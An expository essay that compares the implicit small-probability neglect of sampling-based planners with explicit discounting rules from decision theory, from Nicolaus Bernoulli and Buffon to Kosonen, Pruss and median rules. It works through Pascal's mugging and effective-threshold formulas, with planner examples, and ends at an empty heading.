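# Which explicit decision rule a planner follows when it samples only a few outcomes

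## A planner that samples a few outcomes, and the question it raises

A sampling planner draws a limited number of possible outcomes for each of its options, averages their utilities and picks the option with the highest average. The sample nearly always includes common outcomes but usually misses very rare ones, and a missed outcome has no influence on the choice, however good or bad it would be. The planner therefore behaves much as if it ignored small probabilities, although nobody designed it to. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for three centuries about whether a sensible person should deliberately ignore small probabilities, and they have formulated several exact rules for doing so. It is not obvious which of those rules, if any, the planner's behavior resembles.

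### Expected utility, and estimating it from samples

A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Utility* is a number for how preferable an outcome is compared with the alternatives. To get a prospect's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of prospect X.

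Expected utility theory ranks one prospect at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great (Kosonen, 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on utilitarianism.net, illustrates this with two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. If utility is the number of lives saved, A's expected utility is 1 and B's is 10, so a donor who follows the theory gives to B, even though the donation will probably save nobody.

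One common defence of expected utility theory appeals to the long run. If the same gamble is repeated many times, the average payoff per round will almost certainly settle near the expected utility, by the law of large numbers. The same law makes sampling a reasonable way to plan. An agent can seldom list every outcome of an option, since even a game of Go has far too many possible continuations. But if it has a simulator that produces outcomes at the right frequencies, it can run the simulator several times for each option and average the results. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the first strong computer Go programs, scores a move by the average result of simulated games that begin with it. Sparse sampling, an algorithm by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, draws a fixed number of next states for every action. Practical systems add learned evaluations and ways of steering the draws, which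 the sampling planner leaves out, keeping only the averaging.

The sample budget, n, is the number of draws per option. If the planner compares the two charities with n = 10, the chance that all ten draws for B yield zero lives saved is 0.99^10, or about 90%. B's average is then zero, and the planner picks A. In the other 10% or so of runs, at least one draw is nonzero, so B's average is 100 lives or more and the planner picks B by a wide margin. Over many runs, the estimates for B average out to the correct 10 lives, but no single run of ten draws can produce an estimate of 10.

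The planner's choice depends on how many draws it takes. An outcome with probability p is missing from all n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to one half when p is about 0.69/n. This value of p is the planner's *effective threshold*. The planner's *majority choice* is the option it picks more often when it faces the same decision repeatedly with fresh samples. For the charities, this is A with fewer than 69 draws and B with 69 or more. Below 69 draws, *truncation* usually occurs, meaning that rare outcomes are absent from the sample and so play no part in the choice.

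The law of large numbers gives little assurance to an agent with only ten draws. Kosonen makes a similar objection to the long-run defence of expected utility. In her example, Satan offers humanity about 20 million tosses of a coin so biased that the chance of heads ever coming up is one in a googolplex. Each tails brings fifty years of agony, and heads brings a reward so large that accepting every toss maximises expected utility. Yet refusing every toss is almost certain to turn out better. Accepting would be likely to turn out better only over a longer series of tosses than Satan offers.

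### Pascal's mugging

Ignoring a rare outcome does little harm unless the outcome is enormous, so the hard cases combine tiny probabilities with vast stakes. The best known is *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation; even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of threes more than 7 trillion levels tall. Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that reasons by Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme that assigns higher prior probabilities to hypotheses encoded by shorter computer programs. A very short program can encode a gigantic number, so the stakes in a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, and any tiny imbalance between the possible threats dominates the agent's calculation.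 Yudkowsky had no answer that satisfied him, but he wondered whether people escape the problem because they ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and whether anyone could exploit an AI that lacked this instinct.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 util. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 utils in expectation, compared with 1 for the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

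Pascal is vulnerable to the mugger because his utility is unbounded, with twice as many happy days always being twice as good. If he assigns the offer any probability above zero, and that probability doesn't shrink as the promise grows, some finite promise will be large enough to persuade him to pay. An upper bound on utility would prevent this, because an offer with probability p could then never be worth more than p times the bound. The bound would have to be fairly low, though, and Kosonen points out that Pascal would still pay if it were high enough. She also notes that the standard axioms for expected utility imply bounded utility, so Pascal already departs slightly from the standard theory. Another solution, which she credits to Baumann, is that Pascal's credence should fall faster than the offer rises. This works if the mugger's credibility does fall that fast, but it fails if Pascal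 keeps any credence above zero that the mugger can and will deliver any finite amount he likes.

Suppose the sampling planner is in the alley, and its simulator produces working magic exactly as often as Pascal expects. With a thousand draws, the chance of sampling the reward at least once is about one in 10 trillion. An even chance would take roughly 7 quadrillion draws. Raising the promise from 1,000 quadrillion happy days to 3^^^^3 changes neither figure. A large enough promise can always persuade an expected-utility maximiser to hand over its wallet, but the planner keeps its wallet because its draws almost certainly don't include the reward.

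### Three centuries of deliberate neglect

The idea of deliberately neglecting small probabilities goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, whose letters Richard Pulskamp translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In 1713 Bernoulli sent the French mathematician Montmort a puzzle about a game whose prize doubles with every throw, now called the St. Petersburg game. Its expected payoff is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. In February 1714 Bernoulli concluded that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however great the prize. For the same reason, he thought an ordinary lottery ticket with a chance at one huge prize was worth less than its arithmetical share of the pot. Montmort admired the remark but was unwilling to give up the usual rule.

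In 1728, Bernoulli admitted in a letter to the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer that he could not say how small a probability must be to count as zero, since there is no more reason to ignore a chance of 1/100 than one of 1/99. The idea still faces this problem. In 1768, d'Alembert went further and questioned why an expectation should be proportional to the probability at all, instead of to some power of it.

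In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a specific threshold, based on a danger that sensible people disregard (English translation in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). By his mortality tables, the odds are 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will survive the next 24 hours, and men of that age do not fear dying that day. Buffon therefore treated any chance below 1/10,000 as zero. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, had objected in a 1762 letter that the tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, so 1/100,000 would be a better threshold. Buffon partly accepted the objection but kept his threshold. Later in the same essay, he neglected chances below 1/1,000.

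Bradley Monton gave the practice its modern name, "Nicolausian discounting". According to Kosonen, Monton (2019) argued that people ought to discount very small probabilities to zero, and that each person may set the threshold within reason. Nicholas Smith (2014) argued only that people are permitted to discount them.

The formula 0.69/n allows a rough comparison between the proposed cut-offs and the planner. For each cut-off, the last column gives the number of samples at which an outcome of that probability has a 50% chance of appearing at least once.

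| Proposer | Cut-off | Basis for the figure | Matching sample budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | about 6,900 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | The same, leaving out those already ill | about 69,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference in daily risk of death between men of 47 and 37 | about 100,000 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | about 1.4 quadrillion |

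Bostrom's mugger, at one in 10 quadrillion, falls below every one of these cut-offs. But if a mugger's odds are slightly better than the cut-off, the original expected-value calculation still applies in full. Kosonen regards this as a serious weakness, since a gamble just above the cut-off seems no less objectionable than one just below it.

Ignoring small probabilities also has drawbacks. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares a magician who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Most people would refuse the magician and take the warlord's bet. If the two chances are equally small, a cut-off based on probability alone can't give both answers. Neither can a sampling planner, which is as likely to miss the snow as the magic. The problem may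 not be limited to cut-offs. Francis's *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* explains for non-specialists Beckstead and Thomas's argument that every decision theory must do one of three unattractive things: sometimes refuse a small risk whatever the potential gain, sometimes accept almost certain disaster for a tiny chance of something huge, or give up *transitivity*, the principle that an option ranked above another must also rank above everything below that other one.

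### A rule adopted and a rule that fits

Buffon had reasons for adopting his rule, and he could have consulted it before buying a lottery ticket. The sampling planner contains no such rule. It only draws outcomes and averages them, so saying that it "follows" a cut-off can only mean that the cut-off predicts its choices.

Decision theorists are used to this second sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. The theorem is about the pattern of preferences, so it applies even if the agent never multiplies probabilities by utilities. *Why you must maximize expected utility* refers to a utility function that describes the agent's behaviour, and Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 1*, writes of acting "as if" one were maximising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative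 Theories of Rational Choice* makes a related distinction between expected utility as an account of how people should decide and as an account of how they do.

Several rules can fit the same choice, as Bernoulli's exchange with Cramer in 1728 shows. Both men started from the fact that no sensible person would pay 20 coins for the doubling game. Bernoulli inferred that such a person must regard winning 32 coins or more as impossible. The chance of that is 1/32, so he concluded that the person ignores chances of 1/32 or less, which makes the game worth 2 coins. He also considered a version that keeps the 16-coin prize, whose chance is exactly 1/32, and makes the game worth 2½ coins. Cramer instead supposed that money beyond about 17 million coins brings no further pleasure, and arrived at 13. All three accounts predict the refusal. When pressed, Cramer replied that he had been looking for a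 reason that would persuade himself and had never meant to guess why other people refuse.

A fixed-threshold rule, also called a *de minimis* rule, is the obvious candidate for the sampling planner, but it fits only partly. It treats every outcome below a set probability as impossible. With ten draws, the planner's effective threshold is about 7%. Charity B's 1% chance is well below that, so the rule correctly predicts that the planner will usually give to A. But the rule predicts A every time, whereas the planner picks B in one run out of ten because its estimate of B's chance is then at least ten times too high. The planner's threshold also halves when the sample budget doubles, while Buffon's stays at 1/10,000 regardless of how long he deliberates.

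Expected utility with random error fits the planner's choices poorly, even though its estimates are right on average. If the errors fell evenly on either side of the true value of 10 lives, the planner would favour B most of the time, but with ten draws it usually favours the other charity. A trimming rule, which ignores a fixed share of probability at the best and worst ends of each prospect, fits better because removing the top 7% of Charity B leaves only the outcome of zero lives saved. But trimming and the fixed threshold give the same answer on the two charities. Telling them apart requires prospects on which they disagree, such as a raffle with a good overall chance of winning but so many different prizes that the chance of winning each one falls below the threshold.

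## The explicit rules for ignoring small probabilities

The fixed threshold and the trimming rule both come in several versions, which can assign different values to the same prospect. Monton admitted that he had no finished decision theory. In chapter 4 of her thesis, Kosonen defined a series of rules precisely enough to compute with and tested them for consistency. Most of these rules exist because a simpler one produced an absurd result.

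One of her test cases makes a convenient running example. A random number generator returns a whole number from 1 to 100. Numbers 1 to 49 pay $10, numbers 50 and 51 pay $100, and numbers 52 to 100 pay nothing. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the prospect's expected utility is

0.49 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 6.9.

The threshold, t, is 0.03. Nobody recommends one so high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple and makes the 2% chance of $100 negligible.

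### Naive and lexical discounting

*Naive discounting* is the simplest fixed-threshold rule. It deletes every outcome whose probability is below t and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. Outcomes with the same utility count as one outcome. The value of a prospect X is

V(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o) ÷ Σ p(o), where both sums cover only the outcomes with p(o) ≥ t.

In the example, this gives 4.9 ÷ 0.98 = 5. Martin Smith (2024) uses the same formula in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, where he calls it "de minimis expected utility", but he lets agents count the small risks if they prefer.

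Naive discounting lets a planner refuse Pascal's mugger, but it also gives a free lottery ticket zero value, the same as no ticket, if the chance of winning a million dollars is below t. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state of the world and better in some.

*Lexical discounting* fixes this by ranking prospects by their naive values and breaking ties by ordinary expected utility. The free ticket now beats no ticket. But suppose that number 50 in the running example paid $10 instead of $100. This poorer prospect has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100, so its naive value is 5 ÷ 0.99, or about 5.05, while the original's is 5. The values aren't tied, so the rule ranks the poorer prospect higher. Raising the prize for number 50 from $10 to $100 lowers the prospect's naive value because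 the rule counts the $10 outcome but deletes the $100 one.

### State discounting

*State discounting* ignores improbable states of the world rather than improbable outcomes. Two numbers belong to the same state if each option in the comparison gives the same outcome on both. When an agent compares the original prospect with the poorer one, numbers 50 and 51 are separate states, each with a probability of 1%, so the rule deletes both numbers from both prospects. Each prospect is then worth 5, and expected utility breaks the tie correctly, by 6.9 to 6.

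It is hard to decide which options should determine the states. *Pairwise* state discounting redivides the states for every pair of options, so a prospect's value depends on what it is compared with. The running example is worth 5 when the alternative is a sure sum of money. If the alternative is a ticket that pays $1 on numbers 1 and 2 only, those two numbers become a separate 2% state, which the rule deletes, and the example's value falls to 4.7 ÷ 0.96, or about 4.90.

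Kosonen shows that pairwise comparison can also go round in a circle. Let t be 0.02, and let the same generator decide between three options:

- A pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $10 whatever the number.
- C pays $1,000 on number 1, and otherwise $1.

A beats B because a 2% chance is just large enough to count, which makes A worth $20. B beats C because the rule ignores C's 1% chance of $1,000. C beats A because numbers 1 and 2 are separate states in this comparison and the rule deletes both, leaving C worth $1 and A worth nothing. An agent offered all three has no best choice because each option loses to another.

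*Set-dependent* state discounting avoids the circle by dividing the states once, using every option on offer. With all three options available, numbers 1 and 2 are separate and negligible, so the agent chooses B. If C is withdrawn, the agent chooses A instead, even though it was never going to take C.

Both versions also violate *stochastic dominance* when separate generators determine the payoffs of the original prospect and the poorer one. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer one prospect to another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a higher chance of reaching some level. With separate generators, every state in which either prospect pays $100 is negligible. After the rule deletes those states, the poorer prospect is worth 5.05 and the original 5, so the rule ranks the poorer one higher.

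*Baseline* state discounting compares each prospect separately with the status quo. This gives each prospect a fixed value, which is 5 in the running example. But the poorer prospect is again worth 5.05, so it fails in the same way as lexical discounting.

### Working inwards from the extremes

Stochastic discounting, tail discounting and a trimming rule by the philosopher Alexander Pruss all use cumulative probabilities, which are the chances of doing at least as well or at most as well as a given outcome.

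*Stochastic discounting* builds up a prospect's value one level at a time. If the possible gains, from smallest to largest, are x₁, x₂ and so on, the value is

V(X) = P(at least x₁) × u(x₁) + P(at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + …,

and the sum stops before the first level that the agent has less than a probability t of reaching. In the example, the chance of winning at least $10 is 0.51 and the chance of winning at least $100 is 0.02. Only the first term counts, so the value is 5.1. The rule in effect treats the $100 prize as a $10 prize, whereas naive discounting redistributes its probability among the other outcomes. The poorer prospect is also worth 5.1, and Kosonen again uses expected utility to break the tie in favour of the original. Losses get the same treatment in the other direction.

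The *absolutist* version measures gains and losses from an objective zero on the utility scale, while the *baseline* version measures them from the status quo. Suppose an agent can have $1 for certain, or a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10, and let the probability threshold t be 0.02. An agent with no money takes the gamble under either version, because the loss is too improbable to count. If the agent already has $2,000, the absolutist version applies to final wealth. The gamble leaves at least $1,000 for certain and $2,010 with probability 0.99, which makes it worth 1,999.9, against 2,001 for the sure dollar. The agent therefore refuses the gamble under the absolutist version but still takes it under the baseline version.

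Kosonen thinks the baseline version better captures the reason for discounting small probabilities. On the absolutist version, someone who already thinks they have a fair chance of going to heaven could not dismiss the mugger's offer, because a vast payoff is not improbable overall.

*Tail discounting* comes from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. It puts the outcomes in order from worst to best, removes a probability of t from each end, and rescales what is left. In the example, the bottom 3% consists of outcomes that pay nothing. The top 3% consists of the whole 2% chance of $100 and another 1% from the chance of $10. That leaves a 46% chance of nothing and a 48% chance of $10, so the value is

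0.48 × 10 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 5.11.

The extra 1% matters because, if the rule removed only outcomes that lie wholly within a tail, the original prospect would be worth 5 and the poorer one 5.05, just as under naive discounting. Beckstead and Thomas therefore divide an outcome that extends past the edge of a tail. If two prospects tie, they compare the expected values of the removed tails, while Kosonen compares the expected utilities of the whole prospects.

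In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) considers games in which every outcome is improbable. Suppose a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, each result's probability falls below the threshold and naive discounting ignores every outcome. A rule that ignores outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold is incomplete, because one could start with the worst outcomes, the best or those in the middle.

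Pruss's solution clips the utilities at both ends. For a threshold ε, let T be the smallest level that the utility has at most an ε/2 chance of exceeding, and let t* be the largest level that it has at most an ε/2 chance of falling below. The rule replaces every utility above T with T and every utility below t* with t*, then takes the ordinary expectation. With N = 98 and ε = 0.03, the $1 loss becomes $0, the $98 prize becomes $97, and the game's expected value stays at 48.5.

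Because Pruss splits the threshold between the two ends, his rule with ε = 0.03 ignores at most 1.5% at each end. It therefore keeps the 2% chance of $100 in the running example, and the value stays at 6.9. With ε = 0.06, the rule clips the $100 to $10 and the value is 5.1, the same as under stochastic discounting. The two rules can differ, because Pruss's has no special zero point. If a prospect pays $1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise $10, Pruss's rule with ε = 0.06 raises the $1 to $10 and values the prospect at 10. Absolutist stochastic discounting with t = 0.03 clips only the top of a prospect whose outcomes are all positive, so it values this one at 9.82.

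### Why these rules respect dominance

Beckstead and Thomas point out that tail discounting is an extreme case of risk-weighted expected utility, a theory of attitudes to risk developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. That theory applies a function r to the probability of doing at least a certain amount. The running example has only two steps, from nothing to $10 and from $10 to $100, so its value is

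V = 10 × r(0.51) + 90 × r(0.02).

If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected utility, 6.9. Tail discounting sets r(p) to virtually 0 up to t and virtually 1 from 1 − t upwards, with a straight line in between. The result is then 5.11. The other two rules fit the same formula. Stochastic discounting of gains sets r(p) to 0 below t and leaves it at p otherwise. Pruss's rule sets r(p) to 0 up to ε/2, to 1 from 1 − ε/2 upwards, and to p in between.

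In each case, r never falls as p rises. Raising the prize for number 50 from $10 to $100 increases the chance of winning at least $100 and leaves the chance of winning at least $10 unchanged, so it can't lower the gamble's value. Under naive discounting, raising a prize can lower the value, because deleting one outcome changes the weights of all the others. Pruss's rule still needs a tie-breaker, because without one it assigns no value to a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million dollars.

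Kosonen concludes that stochastic and tail discounting avoid the dominance failures she found in the simpler rules. However, she notes that baseline stochastic discounting must violate stochastic dominance in some other cases, because it ignores uncertainty about anything the agent's choice doesn't affect.

### Choosing by the median

The rules so far all modify an average, but an agent could use the median instead. The economist Charles Manski proposed a general version of this in 1988. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) explains that the agent picks a fraction τ and ranks prospects by their τ-quantiles. A prospect's τ-quantile is roughly the level that its result has a τ chance of falling at or below. A low τ makes the agent cautious, and τ = ½ gives the median.

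A quantile depends on the order of the outcomes but not on the distances between them. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) adds that a distribution has quantiles even when its tails are so heavy that its mean is not well defined.

The running example has a 49% chance of paying nothing and a 98% chance of paying $10 or less, so its median is $10. This is more than its expected utility, and the median would still be $10 if the top prize were a billion dollars. In the earlier formula, r jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. Tail discounting approaches the median rule as its threshold rises towards 50%, leaving only the middle of the distribution. A small change in the odds can also change the median a lot. If two of the $10 numbers paid nothing instead, the median would drop from $10 to zero.

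Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, recommended the median partly because an agent who maximises it turns down Pascal's mugger. *Against Expected Utility* argues that the median usually comes close to expected utility but ignores very small risks. In a single decision, however, the median can ignore much larger risks. A driver who finds seat belts slightly uncomfortable would go without one unless the chance of a crash on that trip were around one half. Armstrong answers that similar choices recur, and that the median and the mean tend to agree over many of them. This works if the driver considers a lifetime of trips together, but it doesn't help with a serious risk that comes up only once.

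### The values side by side

| Rule | What it does with the 2% chance of $100 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | Counts it in full | 6.90 |
| Naive discounting | Deletes it and rescales the rest | 5.00 |
| Lexical discounting | The same, with expected utility as a tie-breaker | 5.00 |
| Pairwise and set-dependent state discounting | Deletes numbers 50 and 51 from every option | 5.00 against a sure sum; can change with the alternatives |
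| Baseline state discounting | Deletes numbers 50 and 51 from this prospect | 5.00 |
| Stochastic discounting, absolutist or baseline, for an agent starting from zero | Counts the $100 as $10 | 5.10 |
| Tail discounting | Removes it as part of the top 3% | 5.11 |
| Pruss's rule, ε = 0.03 | Counts it in full | 6.90 |
| Pruss's rule, ε = 0.06 | Counts the $100 as $10 | 5.10 |
| Median | Ignores the size of the prize | 10.00 |

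A sampling planner that takes 23 draws has an effective threshold of 0.03. About 63% of its samples contain no $100 prize, and over many repetitions those samples average 5. This equals the naive value because looking only at samples without the prize is another way of deleting it and rescaling the rest. Samples that contain the prize once average about 9.1, a value that none of the threshold or trimming rules gives.

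The gap between $5 and $5.11 does little to identify the planner's rule, because chance moves the estimate up or down by about $1 even among samples without the prize.

### The cost of violating Independence

Stochastic and tail discounting have a different problem, which Kosonen considers serious. They violate *Independence*, one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory. Independence requires that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X, with some third prospect Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y with Z otherwise. Any rule that departs from expected utility must violate at least one of the four axioms.

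Her example begins with a bad gamble that gains $1 or loses $1,000,000 with equal probability. Both rules rank this gamble below getting nothing. Now suppose the agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1, and the two options differ only in whether the remaining 2% leads to the gamble or to nothing. With the gamble, the chance of gaining $1 is 99% and the chance of losing $1,000,000 is 1%. Without it, the chance of gaining $1 is 98%. Stochastic discounting with t = 0.02 ignores the loss and ranks the option with the gamble higher, by 0.99 to 0.98. Tail discounting with t = 0.01 does the same, by 1 to about 0.99. The size of the loss makes no difference. Pruss's rule has the same flaw. With ε = 0.03, it also ranks the option with the gamble higher, by 1 to 0.98.

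An exploiter can make money from this reversal. Suppose the agent holds the version with the gamble and will be allowed to swap the gamble for nothing if the 2% event occurs. The agent can foresee that it would accept the swap, which would leave it with the version it ranks lower. It will therefore pay a small fee to remove the option to swap. But it could have kept the same gamble for free by refusing the swap, and would then have been better off by the amount of the fee whatever happened.

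A resolute agent could avoid the fee by deciding in advance to refuse the swap and sticking to that plan. But if the 2% event occurred, the agent would have to accept a 50% chance of losing a million dollars when it could have had nothing instead. Kosonen finds this untenable and notes that, with different numbers, the loss could be as large as one likes and almost certain.

Kosonen (2024) extends the criticism to *Continuity*, another of the axioms, in *Probability discounting and money pumps*. Continuity requires that if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Discounting small probabilities violates this axiom too, and others can exploit both violations.

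### Newer proposals

Kosonen still distinguishes much the same versions in later writing, such as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The larger changes come from people who question whether a low probability is the right reason to ignore something.

Martin Smith compares a lottery in which an innocent person dies if one marked ticket is drawn with a short drive to a pharmacy. With enough blank tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive. A probability threshold that lets people ignore the risk of driving must then also let them ignore the risk of the lottery, which Smith finds unacceptable. He argues that the important difference is that a fatal drive would need some special explanation, such as brake failure, whereas drawing the marked ticket would need no more explanation than drawing any other.

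Smith therefore ignores states that are too abnormal, in the sense of requiring a special explanation, and uses probabilities only to weight the states that remain:

V(A) = Σ Pr(S, given that no highly abnormal state occurs) × u(A, S), summed over the states S.

*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith's reply to critics, adds expected utility as a tie-breaker, which prevents the rule from selecting a dominated option. Unlike pairwise state discounting, this rule ignores the same states whichever options are available.

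All 100 numbers in the running example are equally normal, so Smith's rule would ignore none of them and give a value of 6.9. If the $100 came from a machine malfunction with the same 2% probability, the rule could ignore the malfunction and give 5. A sampling planner would treat the two cases alike.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* changes the probabilities rather than the decision rule. It argues that evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. In the running example, the 2% is known exactly, so this reason doesn't apply and the value remains 6.9. If a sampling planner's simulator used rounded probabilities, the planner would never sample the outcomes rounded to zero, however many samples it drew.

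## Working out which outcomes a planner is likely to miss

Predicting what a sampling planner will ignore takes a description of how it samples and a short probability calculation.

### Describing the planner

Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, in *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, write the planner's estimate of the value of an action a as

Û(a) = [u(o₁) + u(o₂) + … + u(oₙ)] ÷ n,

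where o₁ to oₙ are the sampled outcomes. To apply the formula to a real system, one needs to know what the system draws from, how many draws it takes, whether its options share the same draws and how it combines the results.

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that fits the formula closely. It uses a language model to help with decisions such as which fruit a farmer should plant. The language model lists unknown factors that affect the result, gives each a few possible values and rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts the ratings into probabilities, draws possible states of the world and averages the utilities, with 64 draws per action in its main versions. It cannot draw a possibility that the language model left off its list. The calculations below cover only outcomes that the simulator can produce.

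The number of draws is often small. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), a survey of planning for agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, one sampling method needs more draws than real-time decisions allow. The number can also differ between options. In a common form of Monte Carlo tree search, which Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, explain, the program next tries the option with the highest value of

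average so far + c × √(ln N ÷ nᵢ),

where N is the total number of trials, nᵢ is the number for that option and c is a constant. An option that starts badly gets fewer draws, so each option has its own threshold.

Most tree-search programs keep only a running average for each action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, instead approximate the whole distribution and rank actions by the average of their worst outcomes. Their programs can therefore prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 10 or 0, although the averages are equal. PATSO, one of their two algorithms, stores only values that have come up, so it still misses unsampled outcomes. The other, CATSO, starts with one imaginary observation of every value on a grid. Suppose the grid contains only 0 and 1,000,000, and the program ranks actions by the plain average. After 100 draws of 0, the million still has a weight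 of 1/102, so the estimate is about 9,800. The formula for missed outcomes therefore shows what a planner ignores only if the planner gives unsampled outcomes no weight.

### The chance of a miss

An outcome with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the exact effective threshold:

(1 − p)ⁿ = ½, so p = 1 − 2^(−1/n).

For large n this is close to ln 2 ÷ n, which is where the figure of 0.69/n comes from. The approximation is poor for a single draw, giving 69% instead of 50%, but close for ten draws, giving 6.9% instead of 6.7%.

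An outcome just above the threshold is only slightly more likely to appear than one just below it. To find the probability at which an outcome has some other chance s of appearing, one replaces the half:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n).

| Draws | 5% chance of appearing | 50% chance (effective threshold) | 95% chance of appearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | p = 0.51% | p = 6.7% | p = 26% |
| 100 | p = 0.051% | p = 0.69% | p = 3.0% |
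| 1,000 | p = 0.0051% | p = 0.069% | p = 0.30% |
| 10,000 | p = 0.00051% | p = 0.0069% | p = 0.030% |

With 100 draws, the planner almost always misses outcomes rarer than about 1 in 2,000 and almost always samples those more common than about 1 in 34. Between those probabilities, whether it samples an outcome is largely luck. More draws shift this range towards rarer outcomes, but its highest probability stays about 58 times its lowest.

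The band is equivalent to a cut-off that changes at random from run to run. Each of the planner's n draws can be represented by a random number between 0 and 1, with the rare outcome occurring when the number is below p. The outcome appears in the sample exactly when the lowest of the n numbers is below p. That lowest number is the cut-off for the run, and its median across runs is the effective threshold.

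The top of the band also shows how likely an outcome could still be when it never appears in the sample. If an outcome fails to appear in 100 draws, its probability could still easily be 1% or 2%, yet a plain average treats it as zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with the same problem in safety testing, where a small test can miss behaviour that appears once a model answers billions of requests. They allow for unseen behaviour by measuring how likely each test query is to produce it and extrapolating from the highest of these probabilities, in some cases to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

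Engineers who estimate the chance that a structure will fail often get samples with no failures in them. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) includes a case with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000, simulated in 30 independent runs. At small budgets, most runs contained no failures. By the formula, a run needs about 46,000 draws to bring the effective threshold down to this probability. With 1,000 draws per run, there would be a 64% chance that none of the 30 runs contained a failure. Statisticians give similar warnings. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, cite a textbook's advice that 100 samples are often enough for reasonable inference, but that it may take 2,500 or more to avoid neglecting rare events. Even 2,500 draws have an effective threshold of about 1 in 3,600.

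The relevant probability can fall while a planner gathers information. In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020) tested a planner called DESPOT on a game with two doors. There is a 99% chance that a tiger is behind the left door and a 1% chance that it is behind the right. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10. Opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100 if it is the left door and 10,000 if it is the right. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's correct location 85% of the time.

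DESPOT planned with 500 sampled scenarios, and the chance that all of them miss a 1% danger is less than 1%. But suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the tiger is on the right falls from 1% to about 0.18%, and 500 fresh draws would miss this case 41% of the time. When they do, opening the right door looks like a certain gain of 10, but its expected value is about −8, so the agent should listen again. This may partly explain why DESPOT scored −2.20 on average, while a version designed to sample the dangerous state more often scored 3.75.

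A miss does more lasting damage when the samples also change the simulator. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, study a training method in which a language model answers a question N times and the training program reinforces the correct answers. If all N answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing. Let μ be the chance of any correct answer and τ the chance of one rare kind of correct answer. The probability that the model learns from a group that misses the rare kind is

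(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

The first term is the missing-outcome formula, and the other two exclude groups from which nothing is learned. With μ = 50% and τ = 5%, the result is 45% for two answers, 66% for eight and 19% for 32. The missed kind of answer can then become less likely, which makes the next group more likely to miss it too. A planner that draws new samples from an unchanged simulator doesn't have this problem.

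### The long-shot offer

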